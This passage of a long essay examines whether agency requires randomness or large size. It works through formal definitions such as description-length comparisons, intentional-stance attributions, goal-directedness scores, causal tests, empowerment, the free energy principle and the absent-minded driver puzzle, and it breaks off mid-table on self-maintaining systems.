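| 4 | 5,184 | 10,368 | 1,002 |

The goal description becomes shorter when the triangle sees three cells. If the planner and map took 10,000 bits, the crossover would move to 5,002 contexts, but the triangle would need to see only one more cell to reach it. The number of contexts grows so fast as the triangle sees more cells that even a large error in the number of bits needed for planning barely changes how much a system has to sense.

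Probably the best argument that scale matters to agency is that a system with more sensors can meet more situations, so listing its responses becomes impractical long before stating its goal does. But greater size only makes the list longer, without making the responses serve a goal. With three cells in view there are 4⁸⁶⁴ possible rules, and a planner with four goals can account for only a handful of them. The full list also isn't always the best mechanical description. However many cells a wall-following triangle can see, "turn when there is a wall in front" is enough to describe its behaviour.

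Orseau and colleagues point out a further limit. Suppose the devices include every possible computer program, each with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length (a universal prior). One of those programs is the planner with the map and a goal written into it, which counts as a device because it turns observations into moves. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, the length of an "interpreter" that turns goals into behaviour. In the toy case, even if the planner and map aren't counted in the length of the agent description, its advantage can never exceed about 1,000 bits, however many contexts there are.

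The short device description still contains a goal and a planner, so it doesn't show that we can do without goals. The bound does, however, weaken the case for a sharp boundary between the two families. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for running time as well as length, which makes the difference between agents and devices larger. If agents' planning is still exempt from the penalty, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. The position of the threshold therefore depends on which penalties the observer chooses.

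### A goal for every deterministic system

The triangle could have only four goals, but in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) let an observer attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system. They describe the system by its policy, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs. To attribute a goal and beliefs, the observer imagines an environment that exchanges signals with the system and sometimes registers a "success", which the system can't detect. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and needn't resemble its real surroundings. The attribution fits if no other policy would have a better chance of at least one success in that environment.

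Every system fits some attribution of this kind. For example, if success is impossible in the imagined environment, every policy has no chance of success, so all policies are equally good. That attribution is useless because it doesn't help us predict anything.

An attribution is more useful if it singles out one policy as the best, because someone who knew the goal and the beliefs could then work out what the system would do in every situation. Such an attribution specifies the system "uniquely", although many attributions with different goals may single out the same policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system can be uniquely specified in this sense if and only if it is deterministic.

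*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the proof in two halves. The first shows that a random policy is never the only best one. Suppose a system goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. If always going left would succeed with probability p and always going right with probability q, the random policy succeeds with probability 0.6p + 0.4q. This average can't be higher than both p and q, so either always going left or always going right does at least as well as the random policy.

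The second half constructs a suitable environment for any deterministic policy. At each step the environment sends a random input and registers a success with probability 3/4, as long as the system has so far done exactly what the policy prescribes. After a single departure, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that always departs from it at the third step has only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/4)³ = 63/64. Every other policy also has some chance of departing before its first success, so the original policy is the only one certain to succeed.

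The theorem allows policies of every kind. If only systems with limited memory are allowed, a random policy can sometimes be the only optimal one, as in the absent-minded driver puzzle.

If an agent is a system whose behaviour is explained by a goal, the theorem counts against the claim that agency needs chance. Within this framework, a goal can explain everything a system does only if the system is deterministic. If a system chooses at random between options that serve the goal equally well, the goal doesn't explain which one it takes. If some options serve the goal less well, a random choice will sometimes take a worse one. This is a mathematical form of the objection from luck. Steward could accept the proof but reject the definition, because on her view a thing that merely behaves as if it had a goal isn't doing anything. McGregor and colleagues ask what it takes to treat a system as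 if it were an agent, and leave open whether true agents need something more.

The theorem doesn't show that deterministic systems are agents either. It applies to the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 as much as to the chess program, since we can always say that the cycle "believes" any other sequence would ruin its chances. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent this way would often be useful, and they admit that their framework can't yet tell good attributions from bad ones. They also present the theorem as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, because if every deterministic system is the best at pursuing some goal, we can't tell from a system's behaviour that it belongs to a special class of goal-pursuers.

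Comparing the lengths of the descriptions offers a way to meet this challenge. Describing an environment that punishes every departure from a policy requires describing the whole policy. If the policy is an arbitrary rule for 864 contexts, this takes at least the same 1,728 bits, plus the bits needed to specify the rewards and punishments, so attributing this goal does not shorten the description. A trivial goal can always be found, but not every system has a goal that shortens its description, as "It wants the magenta balloon" does when it is true.

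### States that can count as beliefs

If we attribute beliefs to a system, they should change sensibly as the system receives information. McGregor and colleagues show that an attribution that fits now will still fit later if the observer updates it by Bayes' rule and, unexpectedly, also assumes that the system hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded and could succeed again by pressing A, and a 10 per cent chance that it hasn't succeeded and needs to press B. It should press B, because its choice affects whether it meets its goal only if it hasn't already succeeded.

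Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system as well. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker receives only clues about the hidden state of the world, and each action earns a reward that depends on that state. A machine can count as solving a POMDP if an observer can translate each of its internal states into a set of probabilities for the hidden state, and if the machine then behaves consistently with those probabilities. When a clue arrives, it must move to an internal state whose probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule requires, and its output must be the best action given those probabilities.

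Their example is a machine whose whole state is one number m between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, and a fixed formula gives the next value of m after each clue. Suppose m = 0, so the machine outputs action 1. In the decision problem, the hidden state is then equally likely to be 1 or 2 at the next step, and clue 1 appears with probability 0.2 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. If clue 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives

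(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

and the machine's formula also gives 0.25. Since 0.25 is above 0.1188, the next output is action 2. Edward Sondik had already worked out the best policy for this problem in the 1970s, and the machine follows it exactly. It is deterministic and has one component, so a system can pass this test without any chance or any great size.

The test is both too strict and too generous to mark the threshold of agency. It requires exact Bayesian updating and perfect choices, which hardly any animal could manage. Biehl and Virgo say they adopted these assumptions for precision rather than realism. But every deterministic machine of this type also passes the test for at least one decision problem. We can let the hidden world be a copy of the machine, interpret each of the machine's states as certainty about the state of the copy, and reward exactly the outputs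 that the machine produces. Its "beliefs" will then always be right and its actions always the best. Biehl and Virgo use "agent" for a machine paired with a particular interpretation, which leaves open which interpretations should be taken seriously.

### Goal-directedness as a number

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score where Biehl and Virgo have a test that a machine passes or fails. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. An observer first chooses a decision, such as which way a mouse turns, and a goal, such as getting the cheese. For each level of success that the mouse could have, the observer finds the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. The score shows how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the mouse than a blind guess would. For a decision with k options, it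 is the average of

ln(probability that the policy gave to the actual choice) − ln(1/k).

If there are several decisions, their scores add up.

Suppose the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for a blind guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that turns at random scores 0, so making the mouse's response to the cheese less deterministic lowers its score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely to happen by chance as always reaching it.

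The maximum score depends on the number of decisions. One choice between two directions can score at most 0.69, and a hundred such choices can score up to 69.3. MacDermott and colleagues explain that larger problems offer more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. The number of neurons or equations doesn't affect the maximum. A small circuit that makes a hundred correct turns can score higher than a brain that makes one, so a fixed threshold for agency, such as a score of 10, would make little sense.

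MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of four rows and ten columns, where a simulated walker had to reach the far corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. When they made the walker's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score for reaching the target also fell, even though the walker still followed the best policy, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when the program searched for the goal that best fitted the walker's behaviour, because the walker always headed for the nearest target squares, and that narrower goal was harder to achieve by accident.

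Here too, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the trivial goal of producing its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. A system may also score low because it pursues something that nobody thought to measure, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the world. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about a system's goals, and don't conclude from a low score that the system has none.

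### Whether the observer's choices make agency subjective

All of these definitions require someone to choose which goals to consider, which description language to use or which variables to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition of agency can avoid such choices. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it senses. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of prior decisions about what to count.

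Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what they are doing with it. We can likewise draw a computer program's boundary to include its random number generator or leave it out. That choice affects determinism as well as agency. If the generator uses a truly random physical process, a program that includes it is not deterministic, but the same program without it is a deterministic system with an unpredictable input. Anyone who says that agency needs chance inside the agent therefore has to explain why the boundary should include or exclude the generator.

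Applying the other conditions also involves choices. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model of it. We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has that as its goal, and that a rock aims to convince everyone that it is a rock. The chess program adapts if adapting only requires making different moves in different positions, but not if it requires changing the rule that links positions to moves.

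Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that defining agency by what best explains a system's behaviour "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They say agency could then no longer be an objective feature of anything. They also distrust definitions based on behaviour alone. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and a system may imitate an agent while working completely differently inside. They would rather examine a system's internal workings, and they sort systems into three classes by how the systems process information. This method also needs a boundary around the system, and they acknowledge that boundaries are often fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another.

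A property can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A car may be moving at 100 km/h relative to the road and not at all relative to its driver, and both are facts about the car. Similarly, once we have chosen a description language, there is a fact about whether we can describe a system more briefly by its goal than by its mechanism. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that we have to make one. They concede that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof, and they suggest that we might use predictive or explanatory power to decide which frames to prefer.

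The objection from Kagan and colleagues is stronger against some of these definitions than others. Orseau and colleagues describe their probability as subjective and let it reflect the observer's biases and background knowledge, so two observers can disagree about the same triangle and neither be mistaken. Dennett wanted to avoid this. He called it "intolerable" that something could be a believer to one observer and not to another, cleverer one, and his real patterns exist even if nobody finds them. List still expects many people to find Dennett's definition too dependent on interpretation, because under it anything we can predict well from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. In his argument about the taxi drivers, List instead treats a successful explanation as a reason to believe that there really are agents.

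The choice of frame matters most for systems like the thermostat, where the two descriptions are about equally long and a small change in the language can change which one is shorter. It matters much less for AlphaGo's network, because in any ordinary language the rules of Go and the aim of winning take far less space to write down than the network's weights.

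## Definitions based on cause, information and unpredictability

A recording of the triangle's moves towards the magenta balloon looks exactly like a planner until someone moves the balloon. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on experiments of this kind. Other researchers define agency by how much a system could change its surroundings, how uncertain its actions are or how hard it is to predict. Fully deterministic systems can satisfy most of these definitions, but at least one seems to exclude them.

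### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, for example, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

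The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse starts heading left, it had been heading right because that was likely to get it the cheese.

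The test doesn't need the element of chance in the example. We can remove the ice and keep the cheese on one side unless the experimenter moves it. The experimenter can then change which side the cheese is on and whether the mouse's steering is normal or reversed so that heading left takes it right.

| Cheese | Steering | Mouse heads |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Normal | Right |
| Left | Normal | Left |
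| Right | Reversed | Left |
| Left | Reversed | Right |

A deterministic program that responds this way adapts to every change, whereas a clockwork mouse that always heads right adapts to none. We only have to compare what the same rule does in four situations that the experimenter sets from outside, so the mouse needs just one possible future in each.

A compass needle responds when someone moves a magnet, so responding to the cheese is not quite enough to make the mouse an agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a check in which the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up, lets the mouse learn this, and then moves the cheese again. A mouse that was choosing in order to get the cheese now has no reason to respond, whereas a needle keeps turning towards the magnet whether or not its turning affects anything else.

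Random behaviour can even make a system's decisions and goals harder to identify. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their method correctly identifies all of them. One assumption is that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. Otherwise it might switch between them for no reason, and the experimenter could mistake the switch for a response to the experiment. Their formalism allows a policy to include noise but does not require it.

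The test also does not require a large system, since a single choice between two options is enough. Kenton and colleagues consider this an advantage over Orseau and colleagues' comparison of description lengths, because a rule for one yes-or-no choice is too short to compress.

The thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count the process that trains a neural network as an agent, but generally not the finished network once its policy has stopped changing. The chess program is harder to classify. If bishops began to move like knights and someone corrected the program's list of legal moves, its search would find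 good moves under the new rules without further help. However, it is unclear whether correcting the list only gives the program information about the change or rebuilds the program.

In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a reader objected that physical systems aren't already divided into a policy and the mechanisms it responds to, and asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He contrasted these with "proper agents", which can adapt to a new environment without being redesigned or evolving again. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method can find an agent in one model of the mouse but not in another that is essentially the same, because only one of them represents the mechanisms as separate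 variables.

These objections are serious for anyone who wants a sharp threshold. If we may include whatever process produced a system, many simple devices will count as parts of agents. The definition works best for systems that adapt within their own lifetimes, but none of the objections is a reason to think that such systems need chance.

### Counting the futures a system could bring about

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005 that we could measure how much control a system has over what it will later sense. They called this empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

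max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′|A)],

where A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is what the system senses afterwards, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the actions. The expression in brackets is the information that the action carries about the later sensation. Its maximum is the channel capacity, which engineers use to state how much a telephone line can transmit. Here the system sends the message through its actions and receives it through its own sensors.

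In a deterministic world, each action has one outcome, so H(S′|A) is 0. The largest possible value of H(S′) is then the logarithm of the number of outcomes the system can reach and tell apart. Suppose a robot on an open grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. There are 25 sequences of two actions, but they lead to only 13 cells: the starting cell, the four next to it and the eight two steps away. The robot's two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. It could reach only nine cells (3.2 bits) beside a long wall and six (2.6 bits) in a corner.

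Randomness in the environment reduces empowerment. A reliable switch that turns a lamp on or off gives its user 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of what the user wants one time in ten, empowerment falls to 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, where H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a probability of one tenth. If a coin toss determines whether the lamp is on, regardless of the switch, empowerment is 0.

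The distribution p(a) assigns probabilities to the actions, but the controller need not act randomly. Salge and colleagues explain that we calculate the maximum as if the controller were free to do anything, whatever it will actually do. A robot that always heads north therefore has the same empowerment in a given cell as one that moves at random, and so does one whose program keeps it still forever, provided its wheels would work if it used them.

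This makes empowerment a poor test of agency by itself. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates potential empowerment, the control a system could have, from effective empowerment, the control that a particular set of policies exercises. Its example is a hiker who can stay on a mountain peak, with every trail still available, or walk down one of them. Even effective empowerment doesn't require the hiker to behave randomly. Suppose someone gives the robot one of 13 instructions at random, and it always reaches the matching cell in two steps. Its destination then carries 3.7 bits of information about the instruction, but all of the uncertainty came from the person who gave it.

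Size can raise empowerment, because a system with more working parts may be able to reach more outcomes. But the gain is logarithmic, so the number of reachable outcomes has to double to add 1 bit. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, so that move gives the chess program log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A thermostat that can sense the effect of its heater has 1 bit.

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a system can achieve goals, either. Ji and colleagues prove that, when the number of states is finite and the possible tasks don't favour some directions over others, a state with high potential empowerment also leaves the system well placed for an unknown later task. With continuous states, however, a state can offer unlimited empowerment but almost no ability to adapt to a new task. For example, a robot might be able to reach and tell apart countless positions that are all equally useless.

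### Requiring uncertain actions

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, require the actions themselves to be uncertain. Let S be the state before an action A, and let S′ be the state afterwards. They list three conditions for agency:

- Choice: H(A|S) > 0, so the state leaves some uncertainty about the action.
- Effect: the action carries information about S′ that S doesn't already provide.
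- Asymmetry: H(S′|S, A) − H(S, A|S′) is not zero, so predicting forwards and working backwards leave different amounts of uncertainty.

Hafez and colleagues also calculate a quantity P, the information that S and A together carry about S′, divided by H(S) + H(A) + H(S′). P can't exceed 0.5 in a non-quantum system. In 600 simulations of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, P was about 0.48 and the asymmetry was almost zero. In a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, P was 0.33 and the asymmetry was −0.56. They conclude that the robot has agency and the pendulum doesn't. They attribute choice to the robot because its policies are random, and to language models because they sample their words.

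The figures are less informative than they look. By the ordinary rules of entropy, the asymmetry equals H(S′) − H(S) − H(A|S). If a system has settled down, its states before and after a step have equal entropy, so the first two terms cancel and only −H(A|S) remains. The third condition then repeats the first. The pendulum has no action variable, so its asymmetry has to be close to zero. A series of fair coin tosses would also have an asymmetry of zero, even though the tosses are completely random.

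A low value of P doesn't require choice either. Suppose a machine cycles through eight states, starting from any of them with equal probability, and its action is always a copy of its current state. S, A and S′ each have an entropy of 3 bits, and S and A determine S′, so P is 3/9, or 0.33. The running robot has the same value of P, but this machine is deterministic and its H(A|S) is 0.

The condition on effects also depends on chance. If the state determines the action, knowing the action adds no information beyond the state, so by this measure the action has no effect. The deterministic mouse's steering would count as having no effect on where it goes, even though reversing the steering would send it somewhere else. Kenton and colleagues and Salge and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what would happen if someone changed the action, rather than only observing which actions go with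 which outcomes.

Whether H(A|S) is zero depends on what we count as part of the state. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and suppose a machine's action is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If S includes both bits, it determines the action, and H(A|S) is 0. If S includes only X, the action is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X is, and H(A|S) is 1 bit. These are the lowest and highest possible values for a choice between two actions.

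Hafez and colleagues describe S in one place as the information an agent uses to act, which would include both bits. On that reading, no deterministic system can ever be an agent. Elsewhere they describe S as what the agent observes, which might leave out Y because it is part of the agent's memory. A deterministic system then passes the first condition whenever its action depends on something the observer hasn't recorded. This happens easily. The equations of their own pendulum are deterministic, but they found between 0.13 and 0.17 bits of uncertainty about its next state, which they attributed to estimating from limited data and sorting its angles and speeds into bins.

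As with List's branching, a larger system has more components that an observer can leave out. But if a billion extra components can produce "choice" only because they are unobserved, then H(A|S) measures the observer's ignorance at least as much as it measures the system.

### The free energy principle without noise

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from random fluctuations. It describes how a system changes by the equation

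rate of change of x = f(x) + ω,

where f(x) is a deterministic flow and ω is random noise. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, assume that the noise follows a bell curve. They then look for a boundary around the system, called a Markov blanket. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a single-celled organism, the sensory states might be those of its membrane, and the active states those of the protein filaments underneath.

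Given such a boundary and some further assumptions, the inside of the system behaves as if it were both inferring what is outside and reducing its free energy, a quantity that is never lower than the "surprise", or improbability, of the system's states. This can seem to mean that agency needs noise, because without noise it is unclear what would make any state improbable.

In a one-variable example, the surprise depends on the strength of the noise but the drift does not. Suppose x drifts back towards 0 at the rate −x while noise of strength Γ pushes it around. In the long run, x follows a bell curve centred on 0 with variance Γ. The surprise of being at x is x²/(2Γ) plus a constant, and its slope is x/Γ. Moving down this slope at Γ times its steepness gives a velocity of −Γ × x/Γ = −x, so Γ cancels out and we recover the original drift. We can therefore describe the return to 0 as reducing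 surprise.

If Γ is a million times smaller, the drift is the same. If Γ is exactly 0, the bell curve becomes a spike, and the surprise of any other position is no longer finite. x still returns to 0 without noise, but this tendency can no longer be described in terms of probability in this way. *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems* (2025) also covers the limit where noise approaches 0, in which large departures from the most likely path become exponentially rare.

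Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) go further in a companion paper, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, and associate purposeful behaviour with the absence of noise inside the system. They call a system conservative if the random fluctuations in its sensory, active and internal states are vanishingly small. Such a system responds deterministically to its surroundings, and they show that it looks as if it is seeking the sensations it prefers and gathering information about what causes them. They think large systems tend to be conservative because small fluctuations average out. Mitchell looks for agency in the openness that noise leaves in an organism, whereas on this account growing larger makes a system more deterministic and its behaviour easier to describe as purposeful.

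The surroundings must still be uncertain, or there would be nothing to find out. That uncertainty can exist without true randomness. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) describes the noise term as a summary of "what we don't know about the system", and chaotic but deterministic weather could leave a bird just as uncertain as random weather would. Friston and colleagues also note that we may be able to treat random disturbances in a system's sensors as rapidly changing external states, in which case the system itself has no noise.

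A fully deterministic system can therefore fit the principle, but so can many other systems. Friston and colleagues compare the behaviour of conservative systems to a thermostat's and call the principle "(almost) tautological", because it describes anything that keeps its identity in a certain mathematical sense. They reserve "apparent autonomy or agency" for what they call strange particles, whose active states affect their internal states only through the senses. Such a system has to infer its own actions, as a person might learn that her arm has moved by looking at it. This condition concerns how the system's parts affect one another, so a system that fails it does not qualify by being large or noisy.

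Researchers dispute whether the mathematics supports all of this. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that earlier papers had used two definitions of a Markov blanket, one based on which variables influence which and the other on which variables are statistically related in the long run. Nobody had established how the two were connected. The later papers derive their results differently, but the dispute is a reason not to base a threshold for agency on the principle alone.

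### Unpredictability as a criterion

Azadi's *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) links agency to questions that no algorithm can answer. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its current input, its actions depend partly on those states, and it can both sense and change its surroundings. Azadi argues that an autonomous system that can pursue arbitrary goals must be able to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Such a system could run any program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it ever halts, so some of the system's behaviour is undecidable.

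Azadi's argument uses a deterministic model agent, whose rule gives exactly one next state for each state and input. Azadi accepts that someone who knew the starting state of a deterministic system would have no uncertainty, in Shannon's sense, about what it would do.

However, the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the agent can pursue arbitrary goals. A thermostat arguably meets all three conditions for autonomy, because it stores whether the heater is on, acts partly on that memory and affects the temperature it senses, yet its behaviour is easy to predict. Undecidability also requires unlimited memory. If a deterministic system and its surroundings have a finite number of states between them, they eventually repeat themselves, so we could in principle find out whether they ever reach a given state by running them until they repeat. A brain or computer with a finite number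 of distinguishable states would fail the test, however large it was. Azadi acknowledges that real systems have limited resources.

Azadi also claims that such a system keeps generating new information, because the shortest description of its history grows in proportion to time. This is wrong for a deterministic system with a computable rule. The starting state, the rule and the number of steps are enough to reproduce the entire history. Writing one million in binary takes 20 bits and writing one billion takes 30, so a history a thousand times longer needs only about ten more bits. The time it takes to run the rule may grow quickly, but it doesn't affect the length of the description.

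The physicist Carlo Rovelli offers a less demanding version of the idea. In *Agency in Physics* he distinguishes five uses of the word "agent":

| Kind of agent | What it means |
|---|---|
| External | We ignore the reasons for its behaviour, as with a meteorite that hits the Moon |
| Internal | We could reconstruct its complex inner workings, as with a computer that controls a door |
| Random | Its behaviour is truly a matter of chance |
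| Independent | Its inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct, as with a man deciding whether to open a door |
| Supernatural | It obeys neither deterministic nor probabilistic laws |

Rovelli sees no reason to believe in supernatural agents and considers independent agents the most interesting. He states that an independent agent's dynamics may be deterministic. In his view, what we call agency always depends on leaving some physical links out of our description.

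Adding components usually makes a system harder to reconstruct, so a growing program could start as an internal agent and become an independent one. But the same program could also change back, without being modified, if researchers found a better way to analyse it. That would be odd, because whether a worm acts does not seem to depend on how good our microscopes or computers are.

Rovelli's definition also doesn't require goals. He models agency with a hot body that has no goals but occasionally touches one of several cold bodies and warms it. Which one it warms depends on microscopic details that the description leaves out, so if there are eight cold bodies, the event has eight possible outcomes and produces 3 bits of information. Rovelli shows that producing this information requires an increase in entropy, which helps to explain why agents can affect the future and not the past.

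Cellular automata make the same problem easier to see. Because Rule 110 can carry out any computation, no general method can answer every question about what it will eventually do. Azadi uses it as an example of a process whose outcome nobody can find without running every step. Rule 30 is as simple as Rule 110. A cell's next value is the exclusive-or of its left neighbour's value and a bit that is 1 if the cell, its right neighbour or both are 1. If only one cell starts at 1, that cell's values run 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, ..., with no obvious pattern.

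Neither of them has an evident goal. The cells have no target that they reach by another route if we block the first one. With enough cells, nobody could work out the details of a run by hand, but that wouldn't make the system more like an agent. Someone could use Rule 110 to run a chess program, and then there might be an agent in the row, but only because of how they arranged the starting cells.

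Azadi's theorem makes undecidability only a necessary condition for autonomy. But the paper also presents undecidability as the basis for "a principled distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous systems", which would require undecidability to separate agents from Rule 110. Azadi adds conditions from biology, such as extracting energy from the environment, and denies that any AI system can have real agency, however complex. An ordinary program with unlimited memory can be just as undecidable as Rule 110, so only the added conditions can exclude it.

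Predictable systems can act, too. In *Do Robots powered by a Quantum Processor have the Freedom to swerve?*, Neven, Read and Rees (2021) imagine a child who loves vanilla ice cream and always picks it. An observer could predict her perfectly, and she could answer that she is choosing what she likes and doesn't care who can predict it. If a die roll decided the flavour instead, nobody could predict it, but she would no longer be choosing it. Neven and colleagues also argue that large quantum systems are so unpredictable that physics leaves room for agency, though they admit this shows only that we can't rule agency out.

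### What randomness can add

In some situations, randomness does help a system achieve its goal. The best-known example is the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver is on a motorway with two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 because it leads home, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

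Because he can't tell the exits apart, a fixed policy has to treat them the same way. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each exit, using a new random draw each time. He reaches the second exit and leaves there with probability p(1 − p), and drives past both with probability p². On average he gets

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

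This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The random policy beats both fixed ones, so the theorem that only a deterministic policy can be uniquely best doesn't hold for systems with limited memory.

Randomness partly compensates for the driver's lack of memory. A single bit of memory would let him continue at the first exit and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4. That is 3 more than the best fixed policy earns, while randomness adds 1/3. Randomness helps only if he makes a separate draw at each exit. If he tossed one coin before setting off and followed the result at both exits, he would get either 0 or 1, so he could not average more than 1.

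The draws don't have to be truly random. Let each draw be 0, 1 or 2, and let the driver leave on a 0 and continue otherwise. There are nine possible pairs of draws. In three of them the first draw is 0, and he gets 0. In two, only the second is 0, and he gets 4. In the other four, neither is 0, and he gets 1. The total is 8 + 4 = 12. He could therefore list the nine pairs and use the next one on each trip, and his average after every nine trips would be exactly 12/9, or 4/3.

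The list works because something keeps track of the driver's place in it, even though he doesn't. A pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program whose outputs look random, keeps track of its place through its internal state. The driver and the generator together form a deterministic system with memory, so they can do better than a deterministic driver without memory.

Suppose a cat's brain uses true randomness to vary its route towards a mouse, and a surgeon replaces every source of that randomness with a pseudo-random generator whose output has the same statistics. The cat would still stalk the mouse, go round obstacles and change its approach if the mouse moved. It would do as well in experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues. Its empowerment would be the same, because empowerment depends on what its legs can do. Only H(A|S) might change. It would fall to zero for an observer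 who included the generator's state in S and stay the same for everyone else.

True randomness has one advantage over a pseudorandom generator. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the second wins if the coins match. The second player can't expect to win more than half the time against a truly random coin, but can win every round against a generator after learning its internal state. A predator that could work out its prey's next turn might have the same advantage. This would be a good reason to prefer true randomness in a contest, but not to require it for agency, because a player who loses every round is still trying to win.

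Steward would probably say that the swap could matter even if nobody could detect it. If the noise was the only undetermined thing about the cat and its surroundings, the cat would lose its two-way powers and, by her definition, would no longer be an agent. Her position is consistent, and hidden facts sometimes do matter. For example, a perfect forgery is still not a real banknote. But a banknote's origin matters because people have agreed that only certain printers may make money. It is hard to find a similar reason in the cat's case, since the surgeon hasn't changed what the cat pursues or how well it succeeds.

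Conversely, we could connect the chess program to a lump of radium and use the timing of the next decay to break ties between moves that its search scores equally. Even an observer who knew the position, the code and the contents of memory would then sometimes be unsure of the next move. H(A|S) would therefore be above zero, but the program would search for winning moves exactly as before.

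## Thresholds of organisation, tested on small organisms

Several biologists, philosophers and physicists think that whether a system is an agent depends on how it is built, not on how uncertain its actions are. Some of the conditions they propose exclude every thermostat and chess program, but one might count a single electron as an agent.

### Systems that maintain themselves

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start from an ordinary description of an agent, as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They derive three conditions:

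- Individuality: the system itself, and not an observer, separates what belongs to it from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other.
- Normativity: it does so to meet norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets its own norm? | Agent? |
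|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
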